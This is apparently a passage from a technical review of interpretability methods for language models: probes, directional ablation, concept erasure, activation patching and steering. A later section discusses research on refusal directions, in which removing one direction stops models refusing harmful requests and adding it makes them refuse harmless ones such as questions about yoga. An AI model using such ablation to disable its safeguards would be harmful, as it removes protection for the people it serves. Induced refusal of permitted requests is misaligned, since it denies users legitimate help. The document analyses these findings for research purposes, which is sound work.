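A high held-out AUC does not show that the model uses a direction. Marks and Tegmark demonstrated this by shifting hidden states along directions from different probes. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to label Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE, and measured the effect of each shift on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. With directions fitted on statements about cities, the logistic probe scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified the translations about equally well.

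The example with t and f suggests how this can happen. The logistic direction (0.8, −0.6) equals 1.25t − 0.75f, so moving a state along it also changes the unrelated feature f. The −0.75f term makes the probe accurate by correcting for interference, but the model itself may not use this correction.

Low classification accuracy also did not mean a small effect. A difference of means fitted to likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, scored 0.70, even though probes from that data classified truth poorly overall. Truth and likelihood almost coincide on these translations, so the model may have been responding to likelihood.

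Erasing a direction and showing that probes then fail doesn't settle the matter either. Cho and colleagues did this in five models, and the probes' AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. This confirms that the erased direction held what a linear probe needs, but the result still measures only the probe. Only directional ablation can test whether the model's own answers depend on that direction.

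## Removing a direction and what that shows

Directional ablation, the test of whether a model depends on a direction v, replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Researchers usually take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs v, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it reliably damages that behaviour. It also warns that necessity in this sense doesn't identify what information the component carries.

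Researchers often get v from a probe for some property y, then use the size of the drop to conclude that the model does or doesn't rely on y. This conclusion can be wrong whether the drop is large or small.

### Two copies of one property

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a state of two numbers to explain the problem. Let y be 1 or −1, and let the state store it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first copy has the direction (1, 0). Removing this direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe can read y from the second entry just as accurately.

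Suppose a hidden state stores a variable y in two entries, and we remove the first. If the later layers use the first entry, the model fails even though y is still in the state. If they use the second, the output doesn't change, even though the model may depend on y completely. The experiment therefore shows whether the model uses the first entry, but not whether it depends on y.

Removing the difference-of-means direction erases both copies, as in the French and English example. That direction is (1, 1)/√2, and every state lies along it, so removing it leaves every state at (0, 0).

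It might seem that this works only because the two copies are identical. Suppose instead that each copy has its own independent noise, with a variance of 1:

h = (y + e₁, y + e₂)

Now the copies are separate sources of evidence. The first alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, and both together give it 92% of the time. But removing (1, 1)/√2 leaves

((e₁ − e₂)/2, (e₂ − e₁)/2)

in which y has cancelled out. One projection has removed everything that two independent sources revealed about y.

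Removing the best probe's direction does not always leave only noise. If the second copy is noisier, with a variance of 4, the best probe gives it a quarter of the weight it gives the first, so the probe's direction is (4, 1)/√17. This probe is right 87% of the time. After its direction is removed, a new probe is still right about 65% of the time, whereas removing the difference of means again leaves only noise.

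### Equal averages leave nothing for a linear probe

The example is a case of a general theorem. A linear probe gives each state h a score w · h + b, and training minimizes the average loss. The usual losses, such as squared error and logistic loss, are convex, so the loss at an average score is never more than the average of the losses. The average loss within class i is therefore at least the loss at the class's average score, w · μᵢ + b, where μᵢ is its average state. If all classes have the same average state μ, they also have the same average score, and the probe does no better than one that always outputs w · μ + b.

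*LEACE* (2023) proves that if the class averages are equal, no linear probe beats a constant prediction under logistic loss, and that the converse also holds. So making the class averages equal is both necessary and sufficient to prevent linear probes from detecting a property.

For two classes, removing one direction makes the class means equal. Let d = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference of means and v = d/‖d‖. Projecting out v turns the difference into d − (d · v)v, which is zero. For K classes, the differences between the class means and the overall mean span at most K − 1 dimensions, for the same reason as in neural collapse, and removing those dimensions makes all the class means equal.

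LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is also the name of the eraser that meets this condition with the smallest average squared change to the states. For two classes its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where Σ is the covariance of the states. The correction lies along the difference of means, but its size depends on the state's position along Σ⁻¹d, which is the direction an ideal logistic probe finds. The formula thus uses one direction to measure the property and another to remove it.

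The theorem is a result in linear algebra that holds however a network stores the property, so erasing a binary label by removing a single direction is no evidence that the concept is one-dimensional. A network could keep fifty noisy copies of a yes-or-no property on fifty perpendicular directions, and one projection would still prevent every linear probe from recovering the property. The same would happen if someone labelled the states at random.

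The two truth directions that Bürger and colleagues found make this concrete. Their formula was h = μ + τg + τpq, with τ = ±1 for true or false and p = ±1 for affirmative or negated. Suppose g and q are perpendicular and all four kinds of statement are equally common. The difference of means is 2g, and removing it leaves

h′ = μ + τpq

True and false statements now have the same average, so a linear probe fitted to the whole set learns nothing. But among the affirmative statements alone, the true ones still lie at μ + q and the false ones at μ − q, so a probe separates them perfectly.

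He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found leaks of this kind in medical images. They used LEACE to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube from vectors representing chest X-rays. Chest tubes were strongly associated with the diagnosis. After the erasure, the vectors still revealed which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. The erasure had looked successful because an attack on the vectors did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. The same pattern appeared in all four image models they tested on pairs of facial attributes.

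The theorem also applies only to the states used for fitting, and the averages of new states can differ. It covers only convex losses, not accuracy or AUC. Suppose nine out of ten positive states are at 1 along some axis and the tenth is at −9, while all negative states are at 0. Both averages are 0, yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly, and the AUC is 0.9. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, describe such outliers as the main weakness of removing the difference of means. They propose using a kind of multidimensional median instead, but it is too slow to compute for vectors with hundreds of entries.

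The theorem also does not cover nonlinear readers, and most of a network is nonlinear. In the truth example, a nonlinear reader could recover τ by multiplying the position along q by the polarity p.

### Removing one probe after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, the standard tool before these results. The method trains a linear classifier for the property, projects the classifier's direction out of all the states, and repeats both steps on what remains until no new classifier beats guessing.

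Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it uses. They applied it to GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

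Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from the number of rounds that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span gender in these vectors. The theorem shows why this doesn't follow. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiments, they needed one projection for two classes and two for three classes to match the protection against linear classifiers that nullspace projection gave after 10 to 15 rounds. A nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6%, so the shorter method protected about as well as nullspace projection against nonlinear classifiers too.

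The extra rounds are needed because a classifier's direction usually differs from the difference of means, so removing the classifier's direction closes only part of the gap between the averages. In the example with unequal noise, the best probe needs two rounds for two copies of y at two noise levels. For fifty copies at fifty noise levels, it needs exactly fifty rounds, even with unlimited data, while removing the difference of means still takes one. Errors in fitting each probe add more rounds. The number of rounds therefore depends on the noise and on how the probes are trained, and it is not the dimension of the concept. K − 1 is not the dimension either, because it depends only on how many labels the researcher chose.

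### From erasing a property to testing its use

Erasing a property allows a better test than removing a probe direction. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this approach, which erases a property with nullspace projection, lets the model continue, and measures how its predictions change. The main finding was that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the property for its task.

The result depends heavily on how much else the eraser removes. *LEACE* reports a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment on the language model BERT, using both tools and 18 classes such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a probe still did better than guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with nullspace projection and at layer 11 with LEACE, which did little damage until layer 8. The earlier peak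 is probably due to the loss of hundreds of dimensions, few of which had much to do with part of speech.

Because LEACE changes so little, it can also erase a property at every layer in turn. The table below gives the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The random control removes a subspace of the same size.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
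| Unchanged | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech erased with an older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

This is good evidence that the models rely on linear information about parts of speech, but it doesn't measure how much, because the older method, which also equalizes the class averages, did far more damage in each of these models. Even the LEACE figures may include harm to other features, since word classes differ in much more than grammar.

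### Refitting the probe

Jiang checked whether removing a probe's direction removes the property in trained networks. The networks had four layers and 128 entries per state, and came in five designs: transformers, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two older recurrent types called LSTM and GRU. Each design learned three tasks in four separate training runs:

- Parity: has the input so far contained an odd or an even number of ones?
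- Permutations: which of six possible orders are three objects in, after a series of moves?
- Brackets: how many brackets are open at this point, from 0 to 10?

Jiang trained a probe to read the correct answer from the hidden states at one layer, removed the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on the altered states. For Mamba on parity, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988. For the transformer on brackets, both probes scored 1.000. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 combinations of task, design and training run. As in the two-copy example, the correct answer could still be read from the states after the removal in almost every case, so the size of any drop in the model's accuracy could not show whether the model needed that information.

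This check requires one extra probe and explains some confusing results. On brackets, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy by about a third, although a new probe could still read the depth as well as before. On parity and permutations, Jiang reports drops of only 0 to 4.9%, where 100% means accuracy falls to chance. An appendix gives much larger single-direction drops for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the low range can't hold for every version of the measurement. The result with the refitted probes doesn't depend on which figures are right.

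Jiang then used nullspace projection to remove up to 100 directions, and compared the damage with that from a random subspace of the same size. The relative drop is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that it loses:

| Task and design | Directions removed | New probe afterwards | Chance | Relative drop | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
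| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Permutations, LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On parity and permutations, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while removing random subspaces caused a drop of at most 0.04. Jiang concludes that the networks depend on representations that had looked unimportant when only one direction was removed.

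The random control rules out the number of removed directions as the explanation. But in 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one training run reached the limit of 100 directions before the probes fell to chance, so the erasure was often incomplete. The LSTM on parity lost nearly all its accuracy, while a new probe was still right 86% of the time. Here the larger removal has the same defect as removing a single direction, because the model failed while the property was still present.

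Where the erasure succeeded, a large drop was almost inevitable. For parity and permutations, the tested layer was nearly always the last, with little more than a linear output layer after it. That output layer is itself a linear probe for the correct answer, so if no linear probe can recover the answer, the output layer can hardly do so either. The experiment would be more informative at an earlier layer, where more of the model's computation is still to come.

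The one exception was a training run of Mamba on parity, where removing 23 directions brought the new probe down to 0.514 but didn't reduce the model's accuracy. The final rescaling of the states, which isn't linear, may have made the answer readable again, or the new probe may have missed something that the output layer could still use.

Removing 100 of 128 directions does serious damage whichever ones they are, so the result for brackets is interpretable only with a smaller removal. When 32 directions were removed, the transformer lost 0.83 of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 0.04 for a random subspace. The LSTM lost 0.57 and 0.28 respectively, which is much weaker evidence that the particular directions matter.

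Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models with 768 entries per state, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and removed up to 256 directions. On parity, Pythia lost 0.71 of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba lost 0.89. Removing random subspaces reduced it by only 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. Only 4 of 16 runs reached complete erasure, which Jiang takes to mean that wider states hold the property much more redundantly.

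The number of directions is not evidence for that reading. Parity has two classes, so on the states used for fitting, removing one direction would have been enough to defeat every linear probe under a convex loss. The permutations would have needed five and the bracket depths ten. This is an inference from the theorem, and Jiang did not measure it. If it is right, the 66 to 100 directions for parity reflect how slowly a series of probes closes the gap between two averages, and don't show whether the property occupies one dimension or many.

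### Directions that hold more variance than others

Removing a direction along which states vary a lot changes them more than removing one along which they barely vary. A random direction is therefore a weak control, because in a high-dimensional state it usually holds very little variance. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, usually within 20%. Removing these matched directions never eliminated more than 0.4% of the above-chance accuracy. So when removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy, the amount of variance removed was not the reason.

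Removing a direction can misleadingly appear to have no effect if the removal barely changes the states. Researchers often train probes on rescaled states in which every entry has the same variance. Converting the probe's direction back to the original scale means dividing each weight by that entry's standard deviation, which gives a large weight to entries that hardly vary. For the pretrained Mamba on parity, the resulting direction held no more variance than a random one. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but this small drop is uninformative because the states had barely changed.

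### A drop through a dormant pathway

So far, the removed direction v has at least carried the property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can change a model's output through a direction that seems to play no part in the normal computation. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden entries:

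h = (x, 0, x) and output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first entry varies with x but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third both varies with x and affects the output.

Their intervention is activation patching, which replaces a state's position along v with the position from another input, x′. Take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the ignored entry with the dormant one. The patched state is

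((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. This is exactly what happens if one patches the third entry, so v looks like the place where the network stores x.

Directional ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing v from (x, 0, x) gives (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. By the usual criterion, v is necessary. But setting the first two entries to zero, which removes v and more, leaves the output at x. In the intact network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x to the output and the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, so they cancel. Removing only one of them leaves the other's contribution uncancelled.

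Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smallest GPT-2. They used sentences that mention Mary and John and stop just as John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They trained a direction so that patching it from a sentence with the names in the other order would make the model prefer "John". Success is the percentage by which the patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name, so a score over 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

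Patching the trained direction in layer 8's perceptron scored 46.7%, but patching the perceptron's whole state scored −8%. Removing the part of the direction that the perceptron's output matrix ignores lowered the score to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream scored 140.7%, and a similar adjustment lowered that only to 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. They regard such directions as real facts about distributed representations. The perceptron patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. They also applied the same adjustment to the toy network's third entry, which everyone agrees produces the output, and calculated that the entry kept only 20% of its effect.

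That last figure comes from using a shortened vector without rescaling it to length 1. With a unit vector, the third entry keeps its whole effect, but so does (1, 1, 0)/√2. The adjustment can't distinguish the two in this network, which still supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about using it as a general test. Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy labels are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden entries can make the suspicious direction the working one. In GPT-2 the perceptron is a separate component, and patching its whole state does not push the model towards the wrong name, so it is hard to argue that the component normally carries the information about word order.

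Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison with the whole state into a general check. They prove that if one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. In the GPT-2 case, patching the rest of the perceptron's state must therefore have an effect of about −55%, which slightly more than cancels the trained direction's 46.7%.

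Trained directions often exceed the whole-state effect, largely because training rewards a bigger effect. In one sentiment test, a trained direction in the last state of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, from producing the largest effect to matching the one the network really produces, most of the excess disappeared. A difference of means carries less of this risk because nobody optimizes it for its effect on the output.

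### Choosing layers and controls

The layer where a probe works best is not always the layer where removing its direction does the most damage. In Pythia-160M on brackets, Jiang's probe was most accurate at the last layer, but removing the direction did the most damage four layers earlier. In Mamba-130M, removal eliminated 46% of the above-chance accuracy at one layer but less than 1% four layers later, where the probe worked best.

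Later steps can also rebuild what a removal takes out. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes tests on Ouro, a model that passes its states through the same layers several times. Removing a single concept's direction in the second pass left all 42 of the model's answers intact, while removing ten directions left 6 intact. The ten were those that best reconstructed the whole state, so some of the damage may come from losing other content, but removing only one direction clearly understated how much the model depended on that pass.

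In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) removed a direction at every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to keep later layers from rebuilding it. The model received 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its values, such as one for a message with an unkind premise. It answered 58 and responded to the other 42 with a clarifying question or something similar. The direction was the difference between the average hidden states for these two groups at layer 40, just before the response began.

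Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction on half of the requests and removed it at all 80 layers while the model handled the other half, then swapped the halves:

| Clarifying responses, out of 50 | First half held out | Second half held out |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

The split ensures that the direction works on requests not used to fit it. It also gives two estimates of the direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If they differ only because of independent sampling errors of similar size, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the underlying direction. A direction from a regularized regression separated the two groups about equally well, but its two estimates had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, so it would have been much less reliable to remove.

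Removing the random direction changed the wording of most responses but not how often the model asked for clarification. This is useful evidence that the effect was specific to the fitted direction. The random direction matched the fitted one in length, but in a state with 8,192 entries it probably held far less variance. A direction with the same variance as the fitted one would be a stricter control, and refitting the probe would show whether the model could still distinguish the two kinds of request after the removal. The experiment does show that the fitted direction affects a large share of these responses on new requests. The 9 and 5 that remained could come from errors in the estimated direction, from other directions that carry the same distinction, or from requests that are unclear enough to prompt a question anyway.

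## Adding a direction, and the case of refusal

Steering tests whether a direction v is enough to produce a behaviour, by replacing a hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv

while the model runs, where α is the steering strength. If the behaviour appears, v was sufficient at that strength, for those inputs. It doesn't follow that v is the only direction that would have worked, or that the model normally uses it. In the earlier example of a network with a dormant entry, adding to that entry changes the output, although the entry is always zero in normal use.

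### Why many different vectors work

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision with a simple linear readout: it answers yes if r · h is above a threshold, where r is a unit vector. Steering changes this score by α(r · v). If a state falls short of the threshold by g, the strength it takes to cross is

α = g / (r · v)

If v = r, the required strength is g. For a direction whose cosine with r is 0.5, it is 2g. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and r is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so the required strength is about 64g if the cosine is positive. Half of all directions have a positive cosine with r and would therefore work at some strength. If a random vector with the same length as v usually fails, that shows v is much better aligned with r than a random direction typically is, but it doesn't show that v is the same as r.

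Two effective vectors can even point away from each other. If r is (1, 0), then (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) raise the score equally, although their cosine is −0.5. They move the second entry in opposite directions, so anything else the model computes from that entry will differ.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a more general argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the hidden state h into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. If Jv₀ = 0, then the steering vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect at small strengths, so we cannot distinguish them from the model's outputs, however many we collect. They steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality, once with a difference of means and once with a principal component. The cosine between the two vectors ranged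 from −0.54 to 0.32, but automatic classifiers rated the resulting texts within about a quarter of a standard deviation of each other.

That supports non-uniqueness, although similar ratings could also mean that neither vector did much. The explanation in terms of J fits less well. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as v in the Qwen model, the token scores moved by 41 to 118, about as far as v had moved them (44 to 113). A vector with Jv₀ = 0 would not have moved them at all. They stress that this shift was only about 0.7 times the difference between steering with v and steering with a random vector, but a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, is expected if perpendicular vectors move the scores as far as v does, in unrelated directions. The simple readout explains these results better because a perpendicular vector can change much of the output without changing the one property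 that a classifier measures.

### What the strength does

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. If v is a difference of means, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by

e^(αM(z))

and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. M(z) is the average log probability of z in contexts with the concept, minus the average in contexts without it.

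Suppose a model steered towards joy has to say how it is feeling, and M is 0 for "fine", 2 for "happy" and 3 for "ecstatic":

| Strength α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | under 1% | 14% | 86% |

As α increases, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls. A token gains probability only while its M is above the current average, and that average rises with α, so the token with the largest M eventually becomes the most probable.

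Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small α, the extra loss is about α²/2 times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. It has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model's loss is already at its minimum. The effect on the concept is at first proportional to α, so gentle steering can affect the concept while adding little loss.

At large strengths, a real transformer differs from this model because it rescales states before using them. Once αv is much longer than h, the rescaled state is nearly the same for every prompt, and so is the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested 11 language models and found the predicted U-shaped loss around α = 0, followed by a plateau. At a very high strength, the most likely next words for the joy direction included "happiness" and "laughter". The share of texts that showed the concept mostly followed an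 S-shaped curve, but some models produced strings of punctuation at certain strengths.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) explains this kind of damage by assuming that ordinary states lie near a low-dimensional surface and that the rest of the network becomes less reliable as steering pushes states away from that surface. Experiments in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) support this explanation. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering along a straight line gave outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along a curve fitted to the states gave smooth transitions from one answer to the next.

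### Language choice: reading against control

The language a model answers in is a harmless test case, and anyone can check the result. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, studied seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. To find a language axis at each layer, Srivastav collected hidden states for at least 10,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages and computed the first 150 principal components. The language axis was the component along which the two languages differed most, relative to their spread. The axis therefore has fairly high variance, but Srivastav chose it using the language labels, and it need not be PC1.

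A strength of 1 moved a state by the average distance between the two languages. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, a strength of 5 at layer 18 of 24 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. A random vector of the same length made only 2.7% of them Chinese. But in some larger Qwen models, random vectors also caused a noticeable drift towards English, so comparing against them matters.

Controlling the output language worked much less consistently across layers than reading the language from hidden states. Holmström and colleagues' probes had read the language accurately even where the languages seemed most mixed, and Srivastav's axis is by construction the component that best separates the languages at its layer. Yet in the small Qwen model, adding the axis had little effect on English answers at early layers or at layer 12, and gave strong control only from layer 17 onwards. Switching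 from English to Spanish worked best at layers 5–7 and 17–21. There was no single "language layer" across models.

Removing the axis from any single layer before the last also had little effect on the language of the model's answers. Answers to Chinese prompts stayed close to their usual 89% Chinese characters, whereas removing the axis from the last layer cut the share to 18%. Srivastav therefore regards the axis as one useful part of a broader representation.

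Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight comparisons that involved English. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, across all layers and strengths, 82.5% of attempts to steer from Chinese to English produced English without heavy repetition, while 6.6% of attempts in the other direction produced acceptable Chinese. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier. In terms of the simple readout, the Chinese states behave as if they lay closer to the threshold than the English states, so steering along the same axis needs a different strength in each direction.

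Srivastav also gave the small Qwen model 200 science questions in English and tried to make it reason in Chinese:

| | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid answer format | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under moderate steering, 92.5% of the validly formatted answers were correct, so most of the loss came from formatting. Strong steering controlled the language perfectly but produced no usable answers, so it would have ranked as the best setting if only language had been measured.

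### One refusal direction, or many

Refusal is the best-known behaviour reported to have a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed this direction in 13 chat models as the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

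Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their results support the claims about removing and adding the direction for requests like the ones they used, but don't show that refusal occupies only one dimension. Removing a difference of means makes two class averages equal even if many directions carry the property, and many other directions could also be sufficient. They also derived the direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, so it may combine the harmfulness of a request with the decision to refuse it.

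Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for alternatives. Instead of subtracting averages, they used optimization to look for whole cones of effective directions. A cone here consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which the b's are perpendicular unit vectors and none of the λ's is negative, leaving out the zero vector. Two vectors give a quarter of a plane, and three give a region like the corner of a room. In models from three families, they found cones with up to five dimensions whose directions increased refusal when added and reduced it when removed. The weakest directions in a cone lost much of their effect as dimensions were added, particularly in small models, so "every direction works" is a looser description of the five-dimensional cones than of the smaller ones.

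A single linear readout would also produce a cone of directions that work when added. If N perpendicular unit vectors each have a cosine of 1/√N with r, every direction in their cone has a cosine of at least 1/√N with r. For five dimensions this minimum is 0.45, and it occurs at the edges of the cone. The removal results are better evidence for several directions, because if the refusal signal lay entirely along r, removing an edge of a five-dimensional cone would take away only a fifth of the signal. They are not conclusive, because an optimized vector might also overlap with content that all states share, so that removing it shifts the score by a roughly constant amount, much as steering does.

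Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the cosine between the states and the other direction changed in later layers. They call two directions representationally independent if removing either one leaves the states' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer considered. They found several directions that roughly met this condition and still affected refusal, and removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. These results are the best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. However, they optimized all the directions for the same target responses and searched specifically for independent ones. The experiment therefore shows that several separate directions can influence refusal, but not how many of them the model ordinarily uses to refuse.

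Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether refusals given for different reasons share a direction. They compared 11 kinds of non-compliance in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The requests included ones involving hate speech or crime, incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each kind, they took the difference of means between those requests and benign ones.

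In Gemma 2, the cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. These differences are real and not a result of using only 32 examples per class, because repeated estimates for the same kind of request had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99. The repeated samples must have overlapped for the few kinds with fewer than 64 prompts, but the kinds with 128 prompts gave equally high values.

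These cosines alone don't show that the categories share a refusal component, because nearly all the directions start from the same pool of benign requests. If the benign average and two category averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the benign average have a cosine of 0.5. A model that kept all these kinds of request equally far apart would therefore give the same typical value. The directions do have some further structure, since the safety-related ones were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

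The evidence for a shared component comes from adding the directions. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered models refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the benign ones. In Gemma, adding any one of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The other two models gave mostly similar results, but in Qwen the direction for incomplete requests had no net effect. Rates this close to 100% can't reveal modest differences between directions, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths.

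The simple readout makes this less surprising. If 11 unit vectors all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each of them. If the readout lay along that average, each of the 11 would need only 35% more strength than the best possible direction to have the same effect.

The directions did affect how the models refused. The table gives the most common type of response to 25 harmful requests and its share:

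| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as human | "I can't, I'm an AI" (100%) | Safety or ethics (48%) | Safety or ethics (64%) |
| Incomplete requests | "I don't understand" (76%) | "I don't understand" (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Tasks the model can't perform | "I can't, I'm an AI" (100%) | "I don't understand" (40%) | "I can't, I'm an AI" (84%) |
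| Hate speech | Safety or ethics (72%) | Safety or ethics (88%) | Safety or ethics (100%) |

The separation is strong in Gemma and much weaker in Llama. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild each hidden state from a few of many learned directions. They found a small set of these directions that were active across all kinds of refusal, and many others that were specific to one or a few kinds. This is consistent with a common decision to refuse, expressed in varying wording.

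Removal gave a less uniform result. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety topics fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction fitted to a mixture of all 11 kinds reduced refusals much more broadly. On a pool that mixed the categories, however, removing the safety direction ended only 2–14% of refusals, which is surprisingly little if safety refusals had really fallen so sharply.

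The best argument for a single direction is now that refusals share a component strong enough to decide whether the model refuses or answers, while other components influence the explanation. This preserves the addition claim for most of the directions tested. The best argument for several directions is that the safety direction fails the removal test outside safety topics, and that the fitted direction changes with the reason for refusing, so the stability claim fails too. Both arguments can be right, but the later work rules out the original difference of means as the only refusal direction. These interventions don't test the variance claim, because a direction can control refusal while accounting for very little of the variance.

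### Reliability, and the comparison with prompting

Braun studied steering on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied in size from sample to sample and was unreliable for many behaviours. It was more reliable when the differences between the positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups separated cleanly along the resulting vector. Researchers can check both conditions before they steer. Braun attributes the failures to the model representing some behaviours in ways that a straight line approximates poorly.

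Asking for the behaviour in a prompt often works better than adding a direction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches, along with fine-tuning, in *AxBench*, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting beat every steering method they tested, and fine-tuning came second. Differences of means were among the best tools for detecting concepts, another case in which a direction was better for reading than for control.

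The benchmark also ranked sparse autoencoders poorly, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to select and name the autoencoders' learned directions, steering performed close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that makes low-rank changes to a model's weights. However, fine-tuning had itself performed worse than prompting in the benchmark.

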